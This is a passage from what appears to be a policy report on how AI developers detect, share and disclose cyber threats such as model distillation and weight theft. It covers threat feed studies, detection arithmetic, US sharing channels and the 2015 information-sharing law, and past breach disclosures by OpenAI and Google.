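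OASIS's *Getting Started with STIX 2.1* includes a similar record for a malicious website. In another example, OASIS describes a company that detects malicious activity, writes an indicator and shares it with another member of its community. The recipient's software typically collects the record through TAXII, a protocol for exchanging such data, and compares the pattern with the files on the recipient's machines. If a file matches, an analyst investigates. If the indicator is an address, the recipient can search old connection records for it and block it at the firewall.

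A record can also have an end date, which matters more for IP addresses than for file hashes because rented servers pass from one customer to another. Producers often neglect end dates. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which 46% of respondents were dissatisfied with the failure to remove expired indicators.

STIX can also describe an attacker's methods, which belong to the upper levels of the pyramid, and include ready-made detection rules, but producers rarely use it for either. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources released between October 2014 and April 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses, which belong to the lower levels, made up more than 90% of them. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect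 an attack, and more than half presented their information as narrative text, which someone has to read and convert by hand. About 19% of the data on threat actors was wrong.

### How complete and how timely threat feeds are

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. Some feeds are free, and others cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Several studies suggest that subscribing to a few good feeds would not cover most of what attackers are using.

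For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. They sorted the address feeds into six categories by type of threat. Among addresses listed for scanning the internet, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that had tried to guess passwords, and over 97% in the other four categories. The hash feeds barely overlapped. Data from the same address feeds two years earlier gave similar results.

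Li and colleagues also compared the scanning feeds with an independent record, because low overlap could mean that each feed is good at something different. The record came from a "network telescope", a large block of mostly unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so anyone who does is probably scanning. In three months, a telescope with more than 16 million addresses recorded about 20.7 million scanners. All the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses, the feeds listed only about 10%. Most feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and one took almost nine days.

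Some feeds also mistakenly listed addresses that belonged to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing. A developer that automatically blocked every address on such a list could have cut its own programmers off from GitHub.

Li and colleagues had no access to the most expensive feeds. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, gained access to data from two market leaders when one of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The vendors' data from 2013 to 2018 contained 420,173 indicators. For 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file hashes. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first. This delay is uncertain because it is based on only 16 indicators that one vendor listed first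 and 28 that the other listed first.

Such a small overlap is worrying because each vendor may be missing most of what the group uses. Suppose two vendors together list 1,000 different indicators for one group, and 30 of these, or 3%, are on both lists. If the lists are equally long, each has 515 entries, and each vendor has found only 30/515, or about 6%, of what the other found. If both had drawn their lists at random from everything the group uses, each would be seeing about 6% of the total, which would then be around 8,800 indicators. Real vendors don't draw at random, because they have different customers in different countries. Each may see a large part of what the group does in its own area and almost nothing elsewhere. In that case, 6% underestimates what each vendor sees, but a developer outside both vendors' areas is no better off.

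The newer studies mostly agree. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media in several languages. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. Of the 1,126 that did appear in a feed, the system found 18.7% first, so the feeds were usually at least as fast for the threats they covered. Jin and colleagues found that speed depends on the type of indicator. Their sources shared about 72% of malicious web addresses on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service. Malware signatures took much longer, although the paper cites a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

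*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that the free blogs and reports of leading security companies added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to a defender's other free sources. The paper did not test any paid feeds but suggests they would add little, citing the low overlap between feeds reported by Bouwman and colleagues. Low overlap doesn't support that conclusion, because it means a subscriber to one feed would get mostly new entries by buying another, though those entries may not matter to the buyer.

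The more encouraging evidence for AI developers concerns sharing among organisations with a common problem. A manager at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that his firm often heard about threats from others in its sector before its paid providers reported them. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* studied a community that formed to share indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community therefore added the most new information where it focused on a specific new threat. A few AI developers facing the same intruder are in a similar position, although neither example involved AI companies.

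### Signals particular to AI developers

AI developers also hold evidence that an ordinary threat feed would not contain. What they should watch depends on whether they are worried about extraction, misuse or a break-in.

The useful evidence for defending against extraction is in customer accounts. Accounts are linked if they share a payment method, registration details, a network or a schedule. For instance, if 500 accounts pay with the same few cards, they probably belong to one customer. Payment patterns can also stand out by themselves, such as when someone buys many individual subscriptions at once.

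A third type of evidence is usage that doesn't fit the subscription. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to compare how much an account uses with what it pays for, and to look for traffic as heavy as a company's. Distillation is attractive because the answers are cheap, so a provider that acts on these signals by limiting what each account can collect makes the whole campaign more expensive.

Misuse shows up mainly in prompts, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a Substack essay, describes providers' logs as the clearest source of information about how attackers use AI. But a provider can't see how people use models on their own computers, and it sees only part of an operation that involves several companies' models. According to the essay, Google compares logs from its Gemini model with forensic evidence from real incidents, so it sees both sides of an attack.

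To detect a break-in, a developer should monitor the systems that store its model weights. It can record which person or automated job reads the files, from which machine and at what time, and how much data then leaves the network. This is easier than monitoring customers because the range of normal behaviour is much narrower. If only 40 employees and a dozen automated jobs have permission to read the weights, an attempt by anyone else justifies alerting security staff at any hour. Capping outgoing traffic also gives the security team time to notice a theft, because the files are so large. Copying two terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours.

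Another developer can use the rented server's address, the program's hash and a description of how the intruder moved from documents towards the models. Aldergate's records of who normally reads its weights are of little use to another developer, whose staff and storage are different. Account evidence is easier to share because the same distiller may be a customer of both companies.

### Why one signal is rarely enough

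Suppose 500 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and a signal catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest accounts. Because honest accounts far outnumber malicious ones, the provider gets 9,995 false alarms and 400 correct ones, so only about 4% of the alarms are correct.

If the provider acts only when a second, independent signal of the same quality also flags the account, it catches 320 (80%) of the 400 malicious accounts that the first signal flagged. It also still flags about 100 of the 9,995 honest accounts. About 76% of the alarms are now right, but the provider misses 180 malicious accounts instead of 100.

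| What triggers an alarm | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 400 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Two independent signals | 320 | About 100 | 76% |
| Two signals that honest heavy users often set off together | 320 | 1,999 | 14% |

The arithmetic is the same as in attribution. The odds that a random account is malicious are 1 to 1,999. Each signal appears in 80% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 80. One signal raises the odds to 80 to 1,999, and two raise them to 6,400 to 1,999.

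If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking the single signal's alarms would take more than 1,700 hours, compared with 70 hours for the pair. Bouwman and colleagues found that buyers of threat intelligence cared more about saving their analysts' time than about how many threats a feed covered.

The improvement depends on the two signals being independent. An honest start-up that runs automated tests overnight may use its accounts around the clock, send a lot of traffic and connect from many addresses, all because of those tests. In the third row of the table, a fifth of the honest accounts that set off the first signal also set off the second. The share of correct alarms then falls from 76% to 14%, and a provider that assumed independence would be unaware of the drop.

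The agencies have good reason to urge developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, because signals from one company's logs often have a common cause and so may not be independent evidence. If a second company has confirmed that a group of accounts was distilling its model, and those accounts share payment details with accounts at the first company, the match is new evidence. The match is much weaker evidence if both companies only noticed heavy use, because a legitimate business may use both models heavily.

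Honest heavy users lose some privacy when companies share data to find matches. The companies have to exchange payment details, network addresses or account histories, and perhaps descriptions of what people asked. Most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong. A customer may not want OpenAI to know how much she uses Claude, and a business may regard its prompts as trade secrets. Replacing a card number with a code before sharing it hides the number from anyone who doesn't already have it, but companies that do have it must still be able to recognise the customer for the method to work.

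Wrongly suspected customers also risk losing access. Even in the second row, about a quarter of the flagged accounts are honest. The agencies advise quietly altering a suspected customer's answers, but a provider could first ask the customer to verify their identity or explain the usage. That would warn a real distiller but give an honest laboratory a chance to clear itself. When only 4% of alarms are correct, anything harsher than a closer look would be hard to justify.

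### Whom the official guidance is for

Government agencies have published several guides to AI security in recent years, mostly for the users of AI systems. The 2024 guide *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, was written for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, such as a bank that installs another company's model on its own servers. It also advises on protecting model weights, for example by isolating the storage and limiting the interfaces that can reach it. A developer can follow the same advice, but its task is harder because its researchers need to change the model and many more people have a reason to access it.

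In May 2025 several of the same agencies published *AI Data Security*, which covers the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends tracking where data comes from, checking that nobody has altered it and using digital signatures to prove it. The guidance is again mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations, although much of it applies to model developers too. It addresses poisoned or leaked data more than stolen weights. Guidance from May 2026 covers the separate problem of AI agents, programs that take actions for a user.

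The September 2026 advisory is for AI developers, but it covers extraction, not break-ins. RAND's 2024 study is more useful to a developer worried about an intelligence service inside its network, though its recommendations are voluntary. Much of what would have helped in the known cases is not specific to AI. For example, any software company could have chosen the settings that let the poisoned Axios package into OpenAI's signing job.

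### What publishing gives away

An attacker can read a public advisory as easily as a defender can. If Aldergate publishes the hash and the address, the intruder learns that someone has found the program and may be able to identify the victim. According to Bouwman and colleagues, commercial vendors typically vet their customers so that attackers can't readily see what the vendors have detected.

Publishing indicators can also hurt the attacker. In the Pyramid of Pain, the point of an indicator is to use it quickly enough that the attacker has to give something up. Bouwman and colleagues quote a senior director at CrowdStrike who went further, claiming that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of their infrastructure. The tiny overlap between vendors' indicators makes that doubtful. If each vendor knows only a small part of what a group uses, the group can lose everything on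 one vendor's list and carry on with the rest.

How much a defender loses by publishing depends on the indicator. A hash or an address will soon expire anyway, so a defender loses little by publishing it early and may help identify other victims while it still works. A developer loses more by revealing its exact method of recognising linked accounts, because it may have relied on that method for a year and have nothing as good to replace it. The agencies' advice to monitor the ratio of usage to subscription is a sensible compromise because it shows other developers what to measure without revealing to distillers how much use will set off an alarm.

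When to publish indicators also depends on who the other victims might be. Google could not have contacted everyone who had installed the poisoned Axios package, so publishing the indicators on the same day made sense. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, and their security teams can reach each other directly. If an intruder seems to be targeting those companies one after another, the victim can send the others a full description under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, wait until they have searched their networks and removed the intruder, and then publish the hashes for everyone else. Smaller AI developers that the victim did not think to contact would get the warning last.

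## Through which channels do developers and governments share what they know?

A developer that finds traces of an intruder can send them to a rival developer, an industry body or a government agency, which may pass them to allied governments. The US government has announced several new channels since 2025, but most handle other kinds of information, and the centre it planned for AI security threats is not known to have opened.

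If Aldergate, from the invented case, shared the hash of the intruder's program, its legal protection would come mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a US law that has lapsed twice.

| Recipient | Who may then see the hash | What protects Aldergate |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer, under TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The rival's own staff, where they need it | The label, any contract between the two, and the 2015 Act |
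| CISA | CISA and other federal bodies, including the Justice and Defense Departments | The label and the 2015 Act, which also keeps the hash out of public-records requests |
| Britain's cyber agency, which gets the hash from CISA | British officials, and British companies if the label allows | The label and the understandings between the two governments |
| Readers of a joint advisory | Anyone, including the intruder | The agencies' willingness to leave out Aldergate's name |

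### From one developer to another

The quickest way to share a warning is a message between two security teams that know each other. Warnings in the publicly known cases travelled much this way. For example, outside researchers told OpenAI about the SweetSpecter emails, and OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the July breach as a worried customer. But a start-up with two security staff may not know anyone to call at Google.

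Six large American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a formal alternative in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body founded in 2023. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that all six members have joined a voluntary side agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are unique to the most advanced models and agents. The forum also runs a private channel for threat intelligence. Aldergate's hash would probably count as threat intelligence, but the agreement's wording fits a new way of defeating a model's safeguards better than it fits an ordinary stolen login.

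The forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying. It has no regulatory powers, so it can't order a member to report a break-in.

Little is known about how members have used the mechanism. Meserole called it the first of its kind but gave the subcommittee no example of a warning shared through it. Anthropic reported in February that other companies had seen some of the same distillation activity on their own platforms, but it didn't say whether they had shared information about it through the forum. The companies have reason to keep the details private, since knowing what they tell each other would be useful to an attacker.

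Hugging Face and xAI are not members of the forum, and neither is any developer based outside the United States. An intruder at Hugging Face could endanger the many developers that store models and datasets there. The agencies listed xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. If Aldergate were outside the forum too, it would depend on a member choosing to warn it.

### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

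An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI could reach more companies. The Trump administration promised one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as water or finance. AI companies would probably use it to share threat information with each other and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses.

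In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described the plan for an AI information-sharing centre as "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still weighing how much of the centre government should lead and how much industry should. Andersen also wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. No launch had been reported by early December.

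A private group had meanwhile taken the name AI-ISAC. Its press release of 22 October, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), announced an organisation headquartered at the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private body with offices at the NASA site in Florida. (An ISAO, or information sharing and analysis organisation, resembles an ISAC but needn't serve a single sector.) The release does not describe the organisation as the centre from the Action Plan, although the address and the two former Homeland Security officials who spoke at the launch could give that impression. It also names no AI developer as a member. By April 2024, ITSPmagazine's podcast page *Redefining CyberSecurity* had already introduced the newly appointed head of an AI-ISAC, but it is unclear whether this was the same organisation.

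IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for information technology companies, objected to creating a separate one for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody sets up a separate ISAC for phishing. IT-ISAC already discusses AI-related threats with its members, and the government could send it intelligence today. It has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but it is right that sharing reports of criminals who use AI doesn't require a new centre.

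The argument is weaker for attacks on AI developers. A bank and a software company can both use a warning about AI-written phishing emails, but only a few companies can use a description of how an intruder looked for model weights. A small group of companies with the same kind of storage and the same likely attackers might share more openly than the many members of a general ISAC. That group could still meet inside IT-ISAC. Meserole likewise preferred to build on existing channels because trust takes time to develop. Others want something larger, such as the "AI threat fusion center" that Hersman argued for in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (July 2026).

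### From a developer to the government

In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The playbook explains how to report an incident or vulnerability voluntarily and what the agency may do with the report. According to CISA, it also sets out the protections for information that companies share. CISA wrote the playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. About 150 specialists contributed through two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI, in which they talked through invented incidents.

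Before Aldergate's lawyers agree to send anything, they will want to know who else will get it and whether CISA will publish it. CISA also can't promise to act quickly, and it has lost staff. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in October that CISA was issuing fewer alerts because it had less staff and money.

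Aldergate could submit the hash on CISA's general incident form. The agency updated the form on 9 November 2026, adding questions based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to make it easier to spot two victims of the same campaign. Those questions suit a break-in like Aldergate's better than they suit distillation, which the agencies classified with ATLAS. The form remains voluntary for private companies, and a mandatory rule for critical infrastructure was still under White House review in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*.

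Standard forms may also miss evidence particular to AI. In May, more than 400 participants discussed how to handle AI incidents at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. One difficulty was that a model may answer the same request differently each time, so investigators can't always reproduce what happened. Participants recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST, the NSA and CISA are preparing voluntary guidance.

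A developer can also report an intrusion to an agency it already works with. Many leading developers have voluntary arrangements with CAISI, which tests their models. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement. Contacting an agency directly may be faster than submitting a form, but if one developer tells CAISI and another tells the FBI, the agencies might not notice that the cases are related.

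#### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, which the government launched in July 2026, is a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker could exploit, so it isn't the place for Aldergate's hash. President Trump ordered its creation in June because advanced models were finding such flaws faster than people could check and fix them. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it. They take in reports of flaws that AI models have found, remove duplicates, check the rest and help software makers decide what to fix first.

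Rozen reported in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* that AI developers, including developers of open-source models, and providers of essential services would take part in the group. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not say which ones.

Aldergate's intruder used a stolen login, so there is no flaw for Gold Eagle to handle. If he had exploited a flaw in Aldergate's remote-access software, the company would report the flaw to the software's maker, through Gold Eagle if an AI model had found it and otherwise through CISA's ordinary disclosure system. It would separately report the break-in, the hash and the address through the incident channels. Fixing the flaw would protect every user of the software, but other developers couldn't learn from the fix whether the intruder was already inside their systems.

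#### ANCHOR-CI and the AI task force

ANCHOR-CI is a council in which officials and infrastructure companies discuss security. It succeeds a council set up in 2006, which the Department of Homeland Security abolished in 2025. When Andersen described the plans in February 2026, he said the old council's charter had never explicitly covered cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the new framework would let CISA convene groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and include operators that had no clear place before. Developers could use such a group to plan for an attack or complain about a rule, but an advisory council isn't designed to distribute hashes urgently.

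The government has traditionally organised information sharing around designated critical infrastructure sectors, and AI isn't one of them, so AI developers' place in it is also uncertain. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to designate AI, with CISA as the lead agency.

In October the White House set up an AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its vice-chair Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is developing protocols for AI developers to report cyber incidents to the government, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*.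 At a meeting on 12 November, members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

CISA already receives such reports, but it has been absent from public discussion of the White House AI task force. Geller (2026) noted this on 5 October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and reported four weeks later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the agency was still absent. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may be contributing privately, and it helps run Gold Eagle. But if Michael's protocols create a second place to report, a developer in the middle of an emergency will have to work out which agency to call first.

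### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks for security purposes and share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or with the government. Participation is voluntary. The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA, which has caused some political confusion.

If Aldergate followed the Act's rules when it gave the hash to a rival, a court would have to dismiss a customer's lawsuit over the sharing. The exchange wouldn't break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. If Aldergate sent the hash to CISA, a journalist couldn't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Aldergate would also keep its trade-secret rights, and regulators couldn't use the submission to punish it for lawful conduct.

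These protections have conditions. Before sharing, Aldergate must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, such as the name of the engineer whose login the intruder stole. It must generally use one of the Department of Homeland Security's official routes to be protected from lawsuits over what it tells the government. A phone call to a friend at another agency may not qualify. The official routes automatically pass information to other departments, so Aldergate can't assume that only CISA will see it. The Act covers the sharing but not the break-in itself, so customers could still sue Aldergate for failing to protect their data.

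The Act defines indicators more broadly than security teams usually do. Its definition includes software vulnerabilities, so a report to Gold Eagle may also be protected. It is less clear whether the Act covers distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A distiller that gets around regional blocks through thousands of false accounts has arguably done more than that, and commercial terms may not count as consumer terms. But the company sharing the evidence would bear the risk that these arguments are wrong. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from a definition of distillation attacks.

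#### A law with a week left

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Since then it has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and Congress has renewed it through short extensions attached to government funding bills. The latest extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. That extension became law on 2 September, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

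Most politicians involved want a longer renewal, and the Trump administration supports a simple extension. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants the renewal to include a ban on government pressure to restrict speech, and points to federal contacts with Twitter and Facebook. He objects partly to the agency CISA's work on online disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act.

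The House put a ten-year extension of the cyber information-sharing law in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House text, Section 1706, would also add a definition of AI and update the government's sharing procedures (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a large funding bill that might carry the defence bill, and he hoped to release the text that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The two parties were still arguing over money for the war with Iran.

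On 4 December, the Act was still in force but due to expire a week later, and nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the final bill would renew it. If it lapsed, information that companies had already shared would stay protected. Aldergate could therefore safely send its hash on 10 December, but its lawyers might object to sending it on the 12th. One of Peters's bills would have made the protection retroactive to cover an earlier gap.

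### Is the law what holds sharing back?

Thirty-five business groups told Congress in November that how quickly defenders can respond depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this concern is overstated and that companies share little because government clearinghouses give them too little in return.

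The project's main evidence is the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the free CISA service through which organisations' computers exchange indicators. Using reports by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general and others, the project counts 105 participants in 2024, 18 federal and 87 non-federal. This is 65% below the 2020 peak, which would put the peak at about 300. The number of indicators rose in 2024, but one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

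A service like this would shrink to almost nothing if that one contributor left. It would also miss whatever that contributor missed, which may be a lot, since two leading commercial vendors tracking the same hacking groups had few indicators in common in the study by Bouwman and colleagues. Agencies were reluctant to connect their systems, and many recipients ignored indicators that arrived without an explanation. The participant count may understate the service's reach, because one participant can be an ISAC that forwards indicators to hundreds of members. But AIS shrank in years when the Act was fully in force, so legal protection was not enough to keep people using it.

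That doesn't show that the protection is unnecessary, because the Act also covers direct exchanges between companies, which the AIS figures don't measure. Daniel's experience is more useful. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of lapses and short extensions, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This supports the project's view about established groups, but only weakly, because the Act was in force for most of that year.

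The project also notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long maintained that proper exchanges of technical threat information don't break antitrust law. That should reassure Aldergate about sharing its hash, which gives a rival no information about prices or products. But the agencies' policy doesn't prevent a private company from suing.

Legal fears about sharing hashes and server addresses are probably exaggerated, but developers have better reason to worry about sharing account data. To stop a distiller, which is also a competitor, they may need to compare customers' payment details and then close the same accounts. From outside, this can look like rivals exchanging customer lists and agreeing to boycott another company, and the Act explicitly does not permit either. Meserole had good reason to ask for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law,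 and on when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it.

The project recommends decentralised cooperation as an alternative to clearinghouses. It cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a powerful model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Glasswing is a good example of cooperation on vulnerabilities, but a company gains directly from fixing its own software, whereas a developer that warns a rival about a spy mostly benefits the rival.

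### Secret briefings and allied governments

Governments also hold information that developers lack. The Act directs US agencies to share classified indicators with company staff who have security clearances. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised AI companies intelligence about distillation campaigns, but what they have received is not publicly known.

Classified briefings are hard to use. Suppose the NSA gives Aldergate's security chief the address of a server that a foreign service is using. She can't type it into the company's search tools, which uncleared colleagues can see, until the NSA gives her permission. Agencies often solve this by preparing an unclassified version that gives the address but leaves out how they learned it. A smaller developer with no cleared staff has to wait for that version.

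If CISA passes Aldergate's hash to an ally, different laws apply. CISA's British counterpart is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ, so the hash would be fairly safe from public requests. But Britain has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's broad protection from lawsuits, so a British developer that wants to warn a rival has to rely more on contracts and legal advice.

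In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires member states to let companies exchange threat information voluntarily. Each country has at least one national response team, and the teams share information through a common network. The EU's data protection law still applies, and an internet address can count as personal data under it. Network security is a legitimate reason to process such data, so a developer in Paris can usually send a server address to one in London. Sending the names and payment records of suspected distillers would need a much more careful justification.

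## Why do AI developers hesitate to disclose a breach or name the attacker?

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how the company designed its technology. Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The Star ran the same article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

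The hacker copied the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. According to the two people, the executives did not make the breach public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign state ties that they knew of. No published evidence contradicts that belief, so this is not a known state-backed intrusion, but it is the clearest public example of a leading AI developer choosing not to disclose a successful break-in.

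Neither reason is very convincing. Research discussions are among the things a foreign intelligence service would most like to read, and an intruder can steal them without harming any customers. OpenAI has not published why it thinks the hacker acted alone, and it did not ask the FBI, which might have recognised him from another case. Even if he did act alone, he could have sold what he stole.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated his concerns and that they had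 not led to his departure, but that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the breach. Aschenbrenner had a grievance against the company, and The New York Times acknowledged in its article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. But in the comments the newspaper quoted, Bourgeois responded to the memo without disputing that the breach had happened.

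### Google spoke in 2010 and most other victims did not

Google made the opposite choice thirteen years earlier. It detected an intrusion into its corporate network in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it publicly on 12 January 2010. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, described a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" that originated in China and resulted in the theft of intellectual property. He wrote that the attackers had wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists but had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details. Google had found that at least twenty other large companies were also targeted and was notifying them.

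The security company McAfee called the campaign Operation Aurora. Google had named China but had not said that the Chinese government was responsible, and Helft and Markoff (2010) wrote in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* that this remained unclear. That March, an American official told The Washington Times (2010) that the US government could link the attack to Chinese government organs "with some confidence". The official gave no details, saying that they would make future Chinese attacks harder to identify. A leaked diplomatic cable later provided some support, though it relied on a single source. According to Dark Reading's *Confirmation?*, a Chinese contact had told the US embassy in Beijing that the Chinese government was involved.

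Security researchers told Helft and Markoff that the attackers had targeted at least 34 companies. Adobe admitted it had been attacked but said it did not know whether the attack was connected to Google's. Dark Reading lists only Google, Adobe, Juniper Networks and Rackspace as known targets, which leaves about thirty others. News reports named four more. According to a news FAQ reposted on the blog amitraee (2010), Yahoo and Symantec would neither confirm nor deny an attack, Northrop Grumman declined to comment, and Dow Chemical said it had no reason to think its intellectual property was in danger. Some of these companies may have had nothing to report, since an attacker can target a company without getting in. A person with knowledge of the matter said Yahoo did not believe it had suffered the same attack.

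Google had unusual reasons to disclose the attack. A spokesman said it wanted to warn activists whose accounts might be at risk. Google had also argued with Chinese officials about censorship for years, and in the post disclosing the attack it announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing its offices in China. In March, Google (2010) again gave the attacks as one reason for that decision. Because Google was already prepared to leave China, it had less to fear from Beijing, and the attack helped it explain a decision that would lose it business.

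Google's public account of Operation Aurora may have been incomplete. G5 Cybersecurity's *Operation Aurora hack was counterespionage, not China picking on Tibetan activists* relays a 2013 Washington Post report that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about the targets of US surveillance. Drummond's post doesn't mention it. If the report is right, Google disclosed what made China look bad but omitted a detail that was awkward for itself and the US government, though secrecy rules may have given it no choice.

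### Lawsuits, customers and investors

Companies that hide a cyberattack probably do so because they fear lawsuits, though they usually say the attack was too minor to report. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne make this argument in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), where they write that lawsuits follow a disclosure almost automatically. They studied attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, comparing those the company disclosed with those it hid and an outsider later discovered.

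| | Average fall in share value, three days | Average fall, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Company hid it and an outsider found it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The researchers concluded that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the more serious ones. Another possible explanation is that investors were punishing the concealment. They tried to correct for this and still found a larger fall for hidden attacks. But they could study only hidden attacks that someone eventually discovered, and the sample had just 47.

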